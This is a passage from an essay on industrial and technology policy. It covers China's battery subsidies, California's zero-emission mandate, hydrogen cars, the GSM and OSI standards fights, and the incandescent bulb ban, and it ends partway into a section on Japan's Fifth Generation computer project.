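The nickel figures for 2016 and 2017 come from CSIS's *Chinese NEV Policies Drive Transition Toward More Advanced Batteries*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, and those for 2018 come from Molly's *China gets 56.9GWh of installed power battery capacity in 2018* (2019). The 2020 shares come from the news site Huanqiu, and the approximate 2019 shares are derived from the growth rates it reported for 2020. Figures for later years come from SMM's *China LFP battery output surged 263 YoY in 2021*, CnEVPost's *China Oct power battery installations* (2022), SMM's *Top 15 Domestic Power Batteries in 2024*, CnEVPost's *China EV battery installations rise 40.4% to 769.7 GWh in 2025* (2026) and Gasgoo's *China's Power Battery Rankings in May* (2026).

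CSIS attributes the move to nickel to the subsidy rules, but part of it probably had other causes. Buses used iron phosphate, so nickel's share would have risen without any density rule as car sales grew relative to bus sales. Drivers also wanted more range. BYD's behaviour is stronger evidence of the subsidy's effect. The company had long favoured iron phosphate, yet most of the models it launched after 2018 used nickel-based batteries, according to 42how's *The new energy vehicle subsidy policy is coming to an end* (2021).

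The size of the payments explains both the move and the return. In 2018, a car with a 45 kWh battery and a range of 300 km had a base subsidy of ¥45,000, ignoring the efficiency multiplier. The density multiplier ranged from 0.6 for the least dense battery that qualified to 1.2 for the densest, so the car received between ¥27,000 and ¥54,000, a difference of ¥27,000. In 2019 the base fell to ¥18,000 and the density multiplier ranged only from 0.8 to 1, which reduced the largest possible difference to ¥3,600. In 2020 it was ¥3,240.

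In *China's Electric-Vehicle Makers Switching to Cheaper Batteries as Subsidy Cut Looms* (2021), an executive told Caixin that iron phosphate batteries cost 15% less than nickel-based ones. Assuming, for illustration, that the nickel-based battery costs ¥1,000 per kWh, choosing iron phosphate saves ¥6,750 on this car. The extra subsidy could be four times that saving in 2018, but was only slightly more than half of it in 2019.

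Nickel still gained ground in 2019 because carmakers take years to develop a model and iron phosphate packs first had to reach the new minimum of 125 Wh/kg. They reached it largely through better packaging, as manufacturers began to mount cells directly in the pack without intermediate modules, which left more of the weight for storing energy. Tesla switched its Shanghai-built Model 3 to iron phosphate in October 2020 and cut the price by 14.4%. Huanqiu also quotes the chairman of CATL, the largest battery maker, who expected iron phosphate to gain ground because drivers needed less range as charging points spread.

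The density rule resembles the invented subsidy for cooling units. It had a large effect for about four years, and iron phosphate now has a larger share than before the rule began. The rule may still have had a lasting effect, because it gave makers of iron phosphate batteries a reason to improve them. They had other reasons too, and competition on range would also have pushed them to make improvements. The batteries have kept improving without the subsidy. newmobility.news' *China’s cheap LFP batteries close the gap with NMC* (2026) predicts that densities above 200 Wh/kg will make iron phosphate the default for much of Europe's mass market.

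### Why one rule faded and another lasted

While the density rule was in force, the government also limited the subsidy to vehicles with batteries from an approved list of manufacturers, all of them domestic. The list, which applied from 2016 to 2019, kept out the Japanese and South Korean companies that then led the industry.

Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, modelled the world market for electric cars with and without the list. The list moved production to Chinese suppliers that had higher costs at the time, and Chinese buyers paid more for their cars. But the suppliers gained experience earlier, and China as a whole benefited, while the other regions in the study lost $5.88 billion. If the government had introduced the list in 2021, China would have lost too, because by then additional experience reduced costs less.

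The list's effect continued after the list ended. Chinese companies supplied almost 75% of the battery capacity in the world's electric cars in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Many other factors contributed to that share, including China's huge home market.

Increasing returns could plausibly explain the difference between the two rules. Battery-making experience accumulates mostly within a company, so a few protected years could give Chinese firms a lasting lead over foreign ones. Experience with nickel-based cells did much less to keep nickel ahead, because the same firms also made iron phosphate cells. Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, suggest that manufacturers can typically put a new cathode material into existing cell designs without new production processes, and that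 experience and savings from scale may carry over from one cell type to another. A firm that had learned to make nickel-based cells cheaply had therefore also learned much of what it needed to make iron phosphate ones, so little kept the industry on nickel once the subsidy stopped favouring it.

### What phones and laptops had already paid for

Lithium-ion cells went on sale in 1991, and portable electronics were their main market for about two decades. Ziegler and colleagues compared cells of one standard cylindrical size, common in laptops, from the late 1990s and the early 2010s. The cost per kWh fell from $810 to $210, in 2018 dollars. They divided up the fall with the method that Trancik's group had used for solar modules:

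- Research and development, public and private, accounts for 54%.
- Economies of scale account for about 30%, as a typical factory's output rose from 27 million to 120 million cells a year.
- Learning by doing accounts for 2%.
- Other causes, such as changes in metal prices, account for 14%.

Changes that raised energy density produced almost half of the saving, because a cell that stores more energy spreads the cost of its materials and manufacture over more kilowatt-hours. Electronics firms wanted energy-dense cells for their own reasons, and carmakers later benefited.

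Because cells had become cheaper, a subsidy that would have achieved very little in 1998 could sell cars in 2012. The cells alone for a 60 kWh car battery would have cost about $48,600 in the late 1990s and $12,600 in the early 2010s. The US purchase credit of up to $7,500 would have covered 15% of the earlier cost and 60% of the later one.

Electronics don't account for the whole fall, because governments had been funding research on vehicle batteries since the early 1990s. Ziegler and colleagues do not determine how much electric-car policy improved batteries.

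Barwick and colleagues address that question for 2013 to 2020. Because battery prices are trade secrets, the researchers inferred costs from the prices and sales of cars in 13 countries and from records of which company supplied each model's batteries. Efficient suppliers charge less and sell more, so simply comparing cost with experience would be misleading. The researchers therefore used differences in experience that arose because some suppliers' customers sold cars in countries with more generous subsidies.

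Barwick and colleagues estimate that doubling a battery supplier's experience lowered its costs by 7.5%, or by 9.2% in the revised version of their paper. In the first version, learning accounts for 35.5% of the fall in battery costs and general technical progress for another 39.9%. Without learning, subsidies would have raised worldwide electric vehicle sales by about 30%. Subsidies and learning together raised them by 170%, 60% more than the sum of their separate effects, because each extra sale made later batteries cheaper.

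The 2% and 35.5% figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. Ziegler and colleagues counted only improvements from routine production, mainly fewer faulty cells, and looked at a period when electronics dominated. Barwick and colleagues counted every cost reduction associated with a company's own experience or its rivals'. Together the studies suggest that electronics made lithium-ion cells good enough for cars and that car subsidies then made them much cheaper.

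The subsidies also redirected research. In *Industrial Policies and Innovation*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues find that a 10% increase in financial incentives for electric vehicles led recipients to produce about 4% more electric vehicle innovation. They also find path dependence in what firms invent, as did the earlier study of car patents and fuel prices.

### California's mandate

California tried to create a market for battery cars before the batteries were ready. In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, required the largest carmakers to ensure that, from 1998, 2% of the cars they sold in the state produced no exhaust emissions. The share was to rise to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. Only battery cars could comply, although the rule did not specify a technology.

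General Motors launched its EV1 in 1996 with lead-acid batteries, the type that starts a petrol engine. That year California's Air Resources Board cancelled its zero-emission vehicle requirements for 1998 to 2002, after its advisers found that better batteries would not be ready in time. It later let carmakers meet much of the remaining quota with very clean petrol cars and hybrids. In 2003, after carmakers sued, it also let them build a small number of hydrogen cars instead. General Motors made only about 1,100 EV1s, leased them to drivers, then took them back and crushed most of them.

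When no affordable product can meet a threshold, a regulator must either punish the whole industry or weaken the rule. California weakened its rule several times but never repealed it, so it was still in place when lithium-ion cells became cheap enough. Tesla's first car, the 2008 Roadster, ran on thousands of small cylindrical cells of the kind used in laptops. In 2012 the board set requirements that would reach about 15% of sales by 2025, and in 2022 it adopted requirements that rise to 100% in 2035.

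Under the revived mandate, carmakers earned tradable credits for each zero-emission car, and those that fell short could buy credits from those with a surplus. Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, $11 million, in the first quarter of 2013, after selling $68 million of these credits. The mandate did little to create the battery, but it helped Tesla, which showed how well the battery could perform in a car.

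China adopted a similar system in 2017. Carmakers had to earn credits equal to 10% of their output of combustion cars in 2019 and 12% in 2020, but a single electric car could earn several. A battery car with a range of R kilometres earned

0.012 × R + 0.8 credits, up to a maximum of 5,

before adjustments for efficiency. With a range of 300 km it earned 4.4. A company that made 100,000 combustion cars in 2019 needed 10,000 credits, which it could get from about 2,270 such electric cars. The real requirement was therefore nearer 2% than 10%. The government has since raised the percentage, to 38% in 2025, and reduced the credits per car. Because makers of combustion cars bear the cost, the system can continue after the government stops paying subsidies.

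### Hydrogen cars

A hydrogen car makes its own electricity in a fuel cell, which combines hydrogen from a tank with oxygen from the air. It takes a few minutes to refuel, and in the 1990s and 2000s this seemed a decisive advantage over batteries. California's credits reflected this view. For model years 2015 to 2017, a car with a range of at least 300 miles and fast refuelling could earn nine credits, and in practice only hydrogen cars did. A Nissan Leaf, a popular battery car, earned three.

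Japan backed hydrogen most heavily. Its government planned for 40,000 hydrogen cars by 2020, 200,000 by 2025 and 800,000 by 2030. When Toyota launched the Mirai in December 2014 at about ¥7.2 million, the central government paid around ¥2 million of the price, and some local governments added more. The central government also paid a large part of the cost of building and running filling stations. In the decade to 2021 it budgeted several hundred billion yen for hydrogen and fuel cells, although this included fuel cells that supply homes with heat and power. Japan had fewer than 10,000 hydrogen cars in 2025, under 5% of its target for that year.

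Japan deliberately supported hydrogen fuel-cell cars and subsidized each one more than a battery car, but this support was too weak to overcome the advantages of battery cars. Demand from phones and laptops had made batteries cheap before they went into cars, and fuel cells had no similar early market. Drivers could also charge battery cars at home, while hydrogen cars needed a nearby station, and few companies wanted to build stations for so few cars. Even if the government paid for the first stations, it couldn't slow the improvement of batteries elsewhere.

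China's subsidy scheme covered both designs, which makes it a useful comparison with Japan. In 2017 it offered ¥200,000 for each hydrogen car and at most ¥48,400 for a battery car, including the bonus for density. Battery cars still won easily. In 2020 China dropped hydrogen vehicles from the general scheme and set up separate programmes for them, according to ICCT (2020). Paying four times as much per car did not make up for a design that few people could use. It is therefore hard to blame the failure on Japan's particular choices, though neither country's experience shows how fuel cells would have done if batteries had stalled.

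### Sales after the subsidies

Battery cars have begun to lose some government support. China ended its cash subsidies after 2022, according to *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026), leaving an exemption from purchase tax as the main national incentive for buyers. The share of Chinese car buyers choosing a pure battery car still rose from 21% in 2022 to 28% in 2025, according to Inovev's *BEVs represent 28% of the Chinese market in 2025* (2025). Including plug-in hybrids, which also have a combustion engine, electric cars took more than half of the market in 2025, according to the IEA.

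In January 2026 the government halved the tax relief. Curry (2026) reports that buyers bought 1.75 million battery cars in the first four months, 18.1% fewer than a year earlier. Sales fell only 4.4% in April, which implies a drop of almost a quarter in the first three months. Some buyers had presumably hurried to buy before the tax rose. *2026年3月动力电池月度信息* (2026), from the industry alliance CABIA, attributes a 4.1% fall in installed battery capacity in the first quarter to the tax change and the new year holiday. By May capacity was 25.9% higher than a year earlier, but that figure includes the fast-growing number of electric trucks, so it doesn't prove that car sales had recovered.

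Chinese buyers evidently still respond to a tax change, but sales did not collapse. Battery cars also keep other advantages over combustion cars. The credit rules still apply, and some large cities restrict number plates for combustion cars but give them freely to electric ones. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* puts the value of a free plate in those cities close to the early cash subsidy.

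The European Union has weakened its future rule on car emissions more than its current ones. Under a 2023 law, new cars must emit no carbon dioxide from 2035. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring a 90% cut instead, which would allow some plug-in hybrids and combustion cars. European EV sales grew by 33% in 2025, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Global EV sales reach 20.7 million units in 2025, growing by 20%*. In Portugal, 58% of the new cars and light vehicles registered in September 2026 were battery cars or plug-in hybrids, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *EV manufacturers fail to meet their 2025 expectations*. Canada has frozen its emission standards until 2029.

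The United States has removed the most policy support. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission that California needs for its 2035 rule, and California sued. The purchase credit ended on 30 September. North American electric vehicle sales fell 4% in 2025, even though many buyers rushed to claim the credit before it expired. Several carmakers have since withdrawn from or cut back battery projects, according to the IEA, and some battery makers are turning to grid storage.

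The credit had affected which batteries American cars used. To qualify, a car could not rely too heavily on Chinese materials, and China makes almost all of the world's iron phosphate cathodes. This rule and higher tariffs almost halved iron phosphate's share of American car batteries in 2025, while its global share passed 55%. The sourcing rule thus favoured nickel, as China's energy density requirement had eight years earlier.

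In Arthur's terms, American support for electric vehicles ended while combustion cars were still far ahead in the United States, so a return to combustion cars there is quite possible. A worldwide return looks much less likely, because three-fifths of electric vehicle batteries now go to China and carmakers elsewhere can buy from the same suppliers. American buyers benefit less from the resulting lower costs, since tariffs keep out most Chinese cars and batteries.

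## Mandates, bans and compulsory standards: mobile phones, computer networks and light bulbs

Subsidies and credits make a design cheaper but leave buyers free to choose its rival. Laws can remove that choice, but their results have been very uneven. In 1987 the European Community reserved radio frequencies for a single digital mobile phone system, which became the most widely used in the world. From 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy one family of computer network products, but the world adopted another. From 2009 the European Union, and later the United States, took ordinary incandescent light bulbs off the market, but the bulb that eventually replaced them was not the one European officials had expected.

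### Europe reserves frequencies for GSM

Mobile networks interfere with each other if they use the same frequencies in the same place, so governments license the radio spectrum. For a long time they usually also told licence holders which technical standard to use. According to *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015), governments reasoned that a single standard would prevent interference and make equipment cheaper through larger production runs.

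*Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) describes how Europe and the United States swapped policies on mobile phone standards. In the early 1980s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American spectrum, approved one analogue system for the whole country. European countries typically had one system each, and a phone from one country often didn't work in the next. In 1982 the conference of European postal and telephone administrations set up a working party, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, to develop a common digital system. The group tested rival prototypes in Paris in 1986, and the resulting system took its initials, GSM.

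The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987) then required member states to reserve two bands of 9 MHz exclusively for a pan-European digital service by 1 January 1991, and to plan for its expansion into two bands of 25 MHz as demand grew. The directive calls for digital speech, access for visitors from other member states and a "common specification", but does not mention GSM or any radio technique. Engineers could therefore choose the design, and the law kept competitors off those frequencies. In September 1987 network operators from 13 countries agreed to deploy the new system.

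When it auctioned spectrum for digital phones, starting in December 1994, the FCC instead let each operator choose a standard. Operators used four standards. In one, GSM, phones transmit in short bursts and eight calls take turns on one channel, as the FCC explains. Two others also used time slots. The fourth, developed mainly by the American company Qualcomm, used code-division multiple access (CDMA), in which many calls share a wide channel at once and each has a code that lets the receiver pick it out.

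Europe was well ahead at first. It had over a million GSM users by the end of 1993, a year before the American auctions began. By the end of 2000, over 60% of people in the European Union had a mobile subscription, compared with just under 40% of Americans. According to the ITU's *GSM Case Study*, the world's four main digital systems together had 637 million users by then, most of them on GSM.

These figures are weak evidence about the standard itself. American operators started later because the FCC released the spectrum later, and American subscribers usually paid to receive calls, which made a mobile phone less attractive. Gandal and colleagues add that a common standard matters less for phones than one might think, because the networks are interconnected and a CDMA subscriber can call a GSM subscriber. A shared standard helps mainly when people leave the area their operator covers, which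 happens more often on a continent of small countries. By 2003, three of the standards used in America each had close to nationwide coverage without any regulator requiring it.

GSM might also have won Europe without the directive. Ericsson, Nokia and Siemens all backed it, the operators had promised to build it, and CDMA was not yet a serious alternative, since Qualcomm did not publicly demonstrate its system until 1989. Two large American operators that had started with a different time-slot standard later chose to switch to GSM. The best evidence against this argument is the analogue period, when European administrations chose separately and ended up with incompatible systems. Most of the operators that signed the 1987 agreement were state monopolies, so there was no real market choice for the directive to override. The reserved spectrum probably brought a common system sooner, but it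 did not decide an open contest between GSM and CDMA.

### CDMA returns in the next generation

The third generation of mobile networks (3G) had to carry data as well as speech. Neighbouring cells in a GSM network need different frequencies to avoid interference, while CDMA cells can all use the same ones. CDMA also copes more easily with users who need different data rates, and Gandal and colleagues note that American CDMA networks already offered better data services than GSM networks. Both main proposals for 3G therefore used CDMA. Qualcomm and its customers favoured CDMA2000, an upgrade of their existing networks, while European companies favoured a different version, WCDMA.

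WCDMA was incompatible with existing phones of either kind. Gandal and colleagues suggest that this may have been part of its appeal in Europe, because CDMA2000 would have given Qualcomm's customers a head start. The European standards institute, ETSI, weighted votes by a company's turnover in Europe and required 71% for a decision, so Qualcomm had very little influence there. ETSI approved WCDMA before any equipment existed. The European Union then told operators to offer 3G by the end of 2002, but none did so with WCDMA.

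Some in the GSM camp did not want another mandate. RCR Wireless reported that an alliance of North American GSM operators published a paper by the economist Joseph Farrell, who argued that competing 3G standards would produce more variety and innovation. These operators were a minority in their own market and stood to lose a lot if their government imposed a rival standard.

By January 2003 CDMA2000 had almost 32 million subscribers and WCDMA had 160,000. Gandal and colleagues warned that Europe's policy might prove very costly. But WCDMA eventually overtook CDMA2000. Most of the world's operators ran GSM networks, and WCDMA let them keep much of their switching equipment and their roaming agreements. In 2007 Verizon, a leading American CDMA operator, chose the GSM camp's fourth-generation standard, which does not use CDMA. An evaluator would have judged the European mandate a great success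 in 1993 but a failure in 2003.

The mandate's lasting effect was on European suppliers and GSM operators, which kept their position through two changes of radio technique. The technique that the directive protected was dominant for only one generation. These companies could adopt CDMA because other countries had tried it at full scale. The United States had allowed it, and South Korea's government had made it the national standard. If every large market had required GSM in the early 1990s, engineers would have had much less evidence that CDMA worked.

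Reserving spectrum for one standard also had a drawback that grew with time. WCDMA had to use higher frequencies, which do not carry as far, until the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/114/EC* (2009) opened the reserved ones to it. By then Europe had had 3G networks for about six years.

High-definition television suggests that governments choose better standards when they let rival systems compete first. Gandal and colleagues recount that Japan and Europe each committed early to one system, whereas the United States let several compete before choosing, and most observers think it got the better design. The American government still imposed a standard, but it could compare working prototypes first.

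### OSI and TCP/IP

In the 1970s, computers from different makers usually could not exchange data, the same problem that Europe's early mobile phones had. Engineers agreed on packet switching, which cuts a message into small blocks called packets, but disagreed about how the packets should travel. In a virtual circuit, the network sets up a connection before sending anything, much like a telephone call. In the alternative, packets called datagrams travel independently, and the receiving computer puts them back together. IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies preferred virtual circuits, which resembled what they already sold.

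*The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) traces the split to 1975, when the telephone administrations' standards committee rejected a datagram proposal from Vint Cerf, an American, and Louis Pouzin, who ran a French research network. The French government withdrew Pouzin's funding over the next three years. Cerf joined ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he and Robert Kahn developed the protocols now known as TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) carries each packet separately across any number of networks. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at either end, where it puts packets in order and requests any that are missing.

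Other engineers turned to the International Organization for Standardization and began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Its reference model, which became an international standard in 1984, divides communication into seven layers, from physical cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top. Separate committees then wrote standards for each layer. The computer engineers wanted datagrams and the telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, so the standards included both, which made OSI larger and more complicated.

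Governments in Europe, North America and Asia supported OSI anyway. In 1985 the US National Research Council advised the Defense Department, which had invented TCP/IP, to move gradually to OSI, and the department agreed. According to *History of Computer Communications*, representatives of 19 government organisations began in 1986 to draw up a common purchasing specification, GOSIP. It became a federal standard in February 1989. *GOSIP Overview* explains that from 15 August 1990, agencies had to specify GOSIP whenever they bought new network products or made major upgrades.

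The rule governed what agencies bought but let them decide what to use. In *GOSIP & compliance* (Andy, 2022), part of a mailing-list discussion of internet history, one participant quotes Russell's account of network administrators who resisted the policy and lawfully kept running TCP/IP. Andy is sure that one agency shelved its plan for adopting OSI once it had met the requirement to have a plan. Unused OSI products produced no increasing returns because they gave other users no reason to adopt OSI.

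### Public money behind TCP/IP

TCP/IP also had strong state support, although people sometimes tell this story as a victory of the market over the state. ARPA and another defence agency paid researchers to build the protocols into popular operating systems, including the University of California, Berkeley's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on the ARPANET, its research network, so contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. The National Science Foundation (NSF) also required TCP/IP on NSFNET, the network it built from the mid-1980s to link universities and supercomputer centres.

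The 1983 switch was more like Europe's reserved spectrum than like GOSIP. ARPA controlled a network that its contractors needed, and it could tell whether they had complied by whether their machines connected. GOSIP, a purchasing rule, offered no such check, so for several years two parts of the US government backed incompatible designs. According to the Internet Hall of Fame, the NSF and ARPA consistently supported the Internet in the 1980s while the Commerce Department promoted OSI.

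By August 1990, when the GOSIP purchasing rule took effect, TCP/IP was free and already running. A company that wanted to make OSI equipment had to buy paper copies of the standards, one at a time, and then write the software. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that OSI was more complete but expensive, while a customer could simply load TCP/IP. In 1989 the OSI supporter Brian Carpenter gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990), published the month the rule took effect, discussed how to integrate OSI into the existing Internet. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

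CircleID's *How the Clinton Village Transformed Internet Paradigms* (2016) puts the turning point later, arguing that OSI was still poised to win in 1992 and that Bill Clinton's new administration changed the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with the doubts OSI's own supporters had three years earlier. The White House may have helped the Internet spread, but OSI was in trouble before Clinton took office.

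Russell attributes OSI's failure mainly to its open procedures. Any interested party could take part, so rivals with incompatible aims argued over every detail, and IBM's representatives skilfully steered the work to suit their company. Russell also argues that the Internet's designers only had to satisfy the Defense Department. Crocker (2026), in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, quotes this argument from another participant in that exchange. The US Navy had been a similar customer for the light-water reactor. Neither the Navy nor the Defense Department was trying to set a commercial standard, and Cerf and Kahn did not design TCP/IP for businesses.

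Without either public programme, the market might still have settled on something like TCP/IP. Companies owned many kinds of computers and wanted to connect them, and datagrams suit a collection of unlike networks. Pouzin had arrived at the idea of datagrams in France, independently of the American military. But public spending produced the free software and the large group of connected users that did most to attract newcomers. Without them, many firms might have stayed with the proprietary networks that IBM and other manufacturers sold. Even in 1991, Pouzin considered those networks quicker to install than OSI.

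### Banning the incandescent bulb

An incandescent bulb heats a filament until it glows, and up to 90% of the electricity becomes heat. In 2007 the US Congress set minimum efficiencies that no traditional incandescent bulb could reach. They applied to 100-watt bulbs from January 2012, to 75-watt bulbs a year later, and to 40-watt and 60-watt bulbs from January 2014. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 244/2009* (2009) imposed limits earlier in Europe, in stages from September 2009.

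The European rule set the maximum power, in watts, for a bulb that gives Φ lumens of light. After a transitional allowance for dimmer clear bulbs, the limits were

0.8 × (0.88√Φ + 0.049Φ) for clear bulbs, and 0.24√Φ + 0.0103Φ for frosted ones.

The regulation allowed a clear bulb producing 800 lumens, roughly the output of a 60-watt incandescent, to use about 51 watts, but a frosted one only 15. Halogen bulbs, an improved kind of incandescent that uses about 25% less electricity, could meet the limit for clear bulbs but not the one for frosted bulbs. Compact fluorescent lamps (CFLs), which use 65–80% less, could meet both. Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) were also efficient enough, but in 2009 they could replace only the dimmest bulbs, up to about 25 watts. Although the regulation did not name a successor, CFLs were therefore the only one available for most frosted bulbs.

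The European Commission's *Full Impact Assessment* (2009) considered allowing only compact fluorescent lamps (CFLs), which would have saved 86 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year by 2020. The Commission preferred an option that saved 39 TWh and kept some clear halogen bulbs. Many CFLs warmed up slowly and could not be dimmed, and their light could aggravate the symptoms of about 250,000 people with certain illnesses. In the Commission's calculation for 2020, the average household had about 12 CFLs, 10 halogen bulbs and no LEDs, although the Commission was funding LED research and promised to consider its progress when it reviewed the rule.

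LEDs then improved much faster than the Commission had assumed. Philips launched an LED equivalent to a 60-watt bulb in early 2012. By 2019 the European Union had adopted a new regulation that phased out CFLs with built-in electronics on 1 September 2021 (Swedish Energy Agency and CLASP, 2020). This was only 12 years after it had made CFLs, the expected successor to incandescent bulbs, in practice the main legal kind of frosted bulb. A rule requiring CFLs by name would have kept LEDs out until someone amended it.

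In the United States, halogen bulbs were the first to replace traditional incandescents. *Technology Adoption and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Armitage, 2022) reports that incandescents had 60–70% of sales before the standards. By 2015 halogens had 40–50%. Manufacturers designed most of them to meet the new minimum exactly, so the law at first replaced a very inefficient bulb with a slightly better version of the same technology. LEDs reached about 35% of sales in 2018.

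Europe also had trouble with halogens. The Commission had planned to remove most of them from the market in 2016 but postponed this to 2018. DEA and CLASP (2016) warned that a more efficient class of halogen would remain legal after that, and that if it sold well, it could eliminate half of the energy savings expected between 2016 and 2026.

### Whether LEDs needed the ban

The ban clearly removed incandescent bulbs from the market. American sales of each wattage fell rapidly after its own deadline, and that timing would be unlikely if buyers had simply lost interest. It is much less certain how much the ban contributed to the rise of LEDs.

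The rise of LEDs had many other causes. The key scientific advance, the blue LED, dates from the early 1990s, and makers of televisions and phones paid for much of the later progress. Chinese industrial policy brought in more manufacturers. Armitage finds that the median price of an LED bulb fell by about $3.25 a year once it was on sale, and considers LEDs better than CFLs in almost every respect. LEDs grew from 8% of installed lighting in American homes and businesses in 2015 to 48% in 2020 (Fabris, 2024, *LEDs were nearly half of the installed base of lighting products*). The stricter American standard of 45 lumens per watt, which halogens can't meet, came into full force only in July 2023, according to ICF. LEDs therefore took much of the market while halogens were still legal. The British critique *UK Domestic Lighting Policy* concludes that the earlier campaign for CFLs wasted money,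 because people buy LEDs without coercion.

The ban may even have slowed LEDs down, because people mostly buy a bulb when an old one fails. At three hours a day, an incandescent bulb lasts about 11 months and a CFL is supposed to last over seven years. A home with 40 bulbs replaces about 44 a year if they are incandescent and five or six if they are CFLs. Households that switched to CFLs early therefore had few bulbs to replace when LEDs arrived.

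Armitage estimated the size of this effect from sales in 852 American counties between 2010 and 2018. The model tracks which bulbs each type of household owns and when they are likely to fail, then simulates sales under different policies. Introducing the standards in 2012 led to 35.6% fewer LED sales over the period than waiting until 2018. Subsidies for CFLs also reduced LED sales. Starting in 2012 still caused about 2.5% less climate damage per hour of lighting than starting in 2018, because it kept the worst bulbs off the market in the meantime.

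The simulation assumes that LEDs would have arrived at the same time, with the same quality, under any policy. That is plausible given how much of the technology came from the screen industry, but it means the model cannot be used to test whether the prospect of a ban encouraged companies to develop better LEDs. International figures fit the idea that intermediate bulbs delayed LEDs. The IEA's *The next wave of LED lighting* (2026) puts the LED share of installed lamps in Europe and North America 10–20% below that in China and India, and attributes the gap to the CFLs and improved halogens that richer countries already had. China and India also ran large LED programmes, which may explain part of the gap.

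The change now looks permanent. The share of American households that mainly use LEDs indoors rose from 4% in 2015 to 63% in 2024, according to the EIA's *More U.S. homes used LEDs over other bulb types for indoor lighting* (2026). The share mainly using CFLs fell from 32% to 7%, and the share mainly using incandescents or halogens fell from 31% to 10%.

### What each rule required officials to know

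The three rules worked on different things, so officials needed different knowledge to use them well.

| Rule | What the state controlled | What officials had to know | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive spectrum | An input that every operator needed | That one system would stay good enough while the reservation lasted | Better designs can't enter |
| Purchasing rule | Its own orders | That suppliers would soon offer products its staff wanted to use | Staff use something else |
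| Ban | The sale of the old product | That buyers could already get an acceptable substitute | Buyers suffer or the state backs down |

Exclusive control of an input is the strongest of these instruments, because an operator cannot run a network without frequencies. It also requires the most foresight. The European directive reduced the foresight needed by leaving the design to engineers who had tested prototypes, but someone still had to judge how long to reserve the band for one system.

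The effect of a government purchasing rule is limited by the state's share of the market and its control over its own staff. American officials also chose the OSI networking standards from their specifications, before they could compare finished products. India's bulk purchases of LED bulbs worked much better. According to the IEA, they cut prices sharply and led to the nationwide replacement of older bulbs. The Indian government was buying a product that already worked, and households had good reason to use it.

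Of these policies, a ban requires officials to know the least about which technology will win. The Commission was wrong about CFLs, but its rule still removed incandescent bulbs and allowed LEDs to replace them when they were ready. This worked only because people could already buy tolerable alternatives in 2009, which was not true of battery cars when California adopted its mandate in 1990. A ban also gives officials little control over what comes next. In the United States, halogens came first, and lawmakers needed another rule to remove them.

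## Betting on one design: Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) chose a replacement for existing computers while they were still improving rapidly, whereas a ban removes an old product and leaves others to find the replacement. MITI's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project spent eleven years and about ¥54 billion developing computers for one style of programming, logic programming. MITI and private companies jointly set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to run the project.

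The name came from a common way of grouping computers into generations by their components. The first generation used vacuum tubes, the second used transistors and the third used integrated circuits. The fourth, which was then arriving, used chips with very large numbers of circuits. MITI wanted the fifth to differ in how it worked. Its machines would reason from stored knowledge, using many processors at once.

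### What the ministry set out to build

MITI's earlier computer projects had mostly helped Japanese companies catch up with foreign ones. A planning committee met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981 to choose a more original project. Koichi Furukawa, a leader of ICOT's research, describes a deliberate and risky move towards contributing to science worldwide, in a history reproduced in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993).

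According to *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), by Carl Hewitt, a long-standing critic of logic programming, MITI also hoped to leapfrog the American computer industry and to answer the charge that Japan only copied. Logic programming suited both aims because most of the work on it had been done outside the United States.

The committee's target was a final prototype with about 1,000 processors that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). An inference is a single step of reasoning.

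The public expected much more, including computers that could translate and converse like people. But before the project began, ICOT's planners had dropped machine translation from its goals, along with most work on recognising patterns such as speech and images. MITI had just finished a ten-year, roughly ¥22 billion project on pattern recognition. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, considers it one of the ministry's more useful software projects because it contributed to products such as post office machines that read addresses.

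### How a logic program draws a conclusion

A logic program consists of facts and rules. This one has three lines:

```
parent(aiko, ken).
parent(ken, yumi).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The facts are that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent. The rule is that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some person Y and Y is a parent of Z.

Suppose a user types `grandparent(aiko, Who)` to ask whose grandparent Aiko is. The system matches the question to the left side of the rule and sets X to Aiko. It must then find a child of Aiko and a child of that child. The first fact gives Ken, so Y becomes Ken. The second fact gives Yumi, which answers the question after three inferences. The programmer never wrote a procedure for finding grandchildren, and the same three lines can also find Yumi's grandparents.

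A group in Marseille built Prolog, the first popular language of this kind, in 1972 to process French. An ordinary Prolog system tries one possibility at a time and, when one fails, goes back to try the next, which is called backtracking. If Aiko had three children, it would try Ken first and move on to the next child if Ken had no children.

The logic doesn't require that order. Three processors could each take one child and look for grandchildren at the same time, which is called or-parallelism. In and-parallelism, different processors work on different goals of the same rule, which is easiest when neither goal depends on the other's answer. Most programming languages make the programmer specify a sequence of operations, and someone then has to work out which ones can safely overlap. A logic program leaves much of the sequence open, so ICOT's designers expected the computer to divide up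 the work largely by itself.

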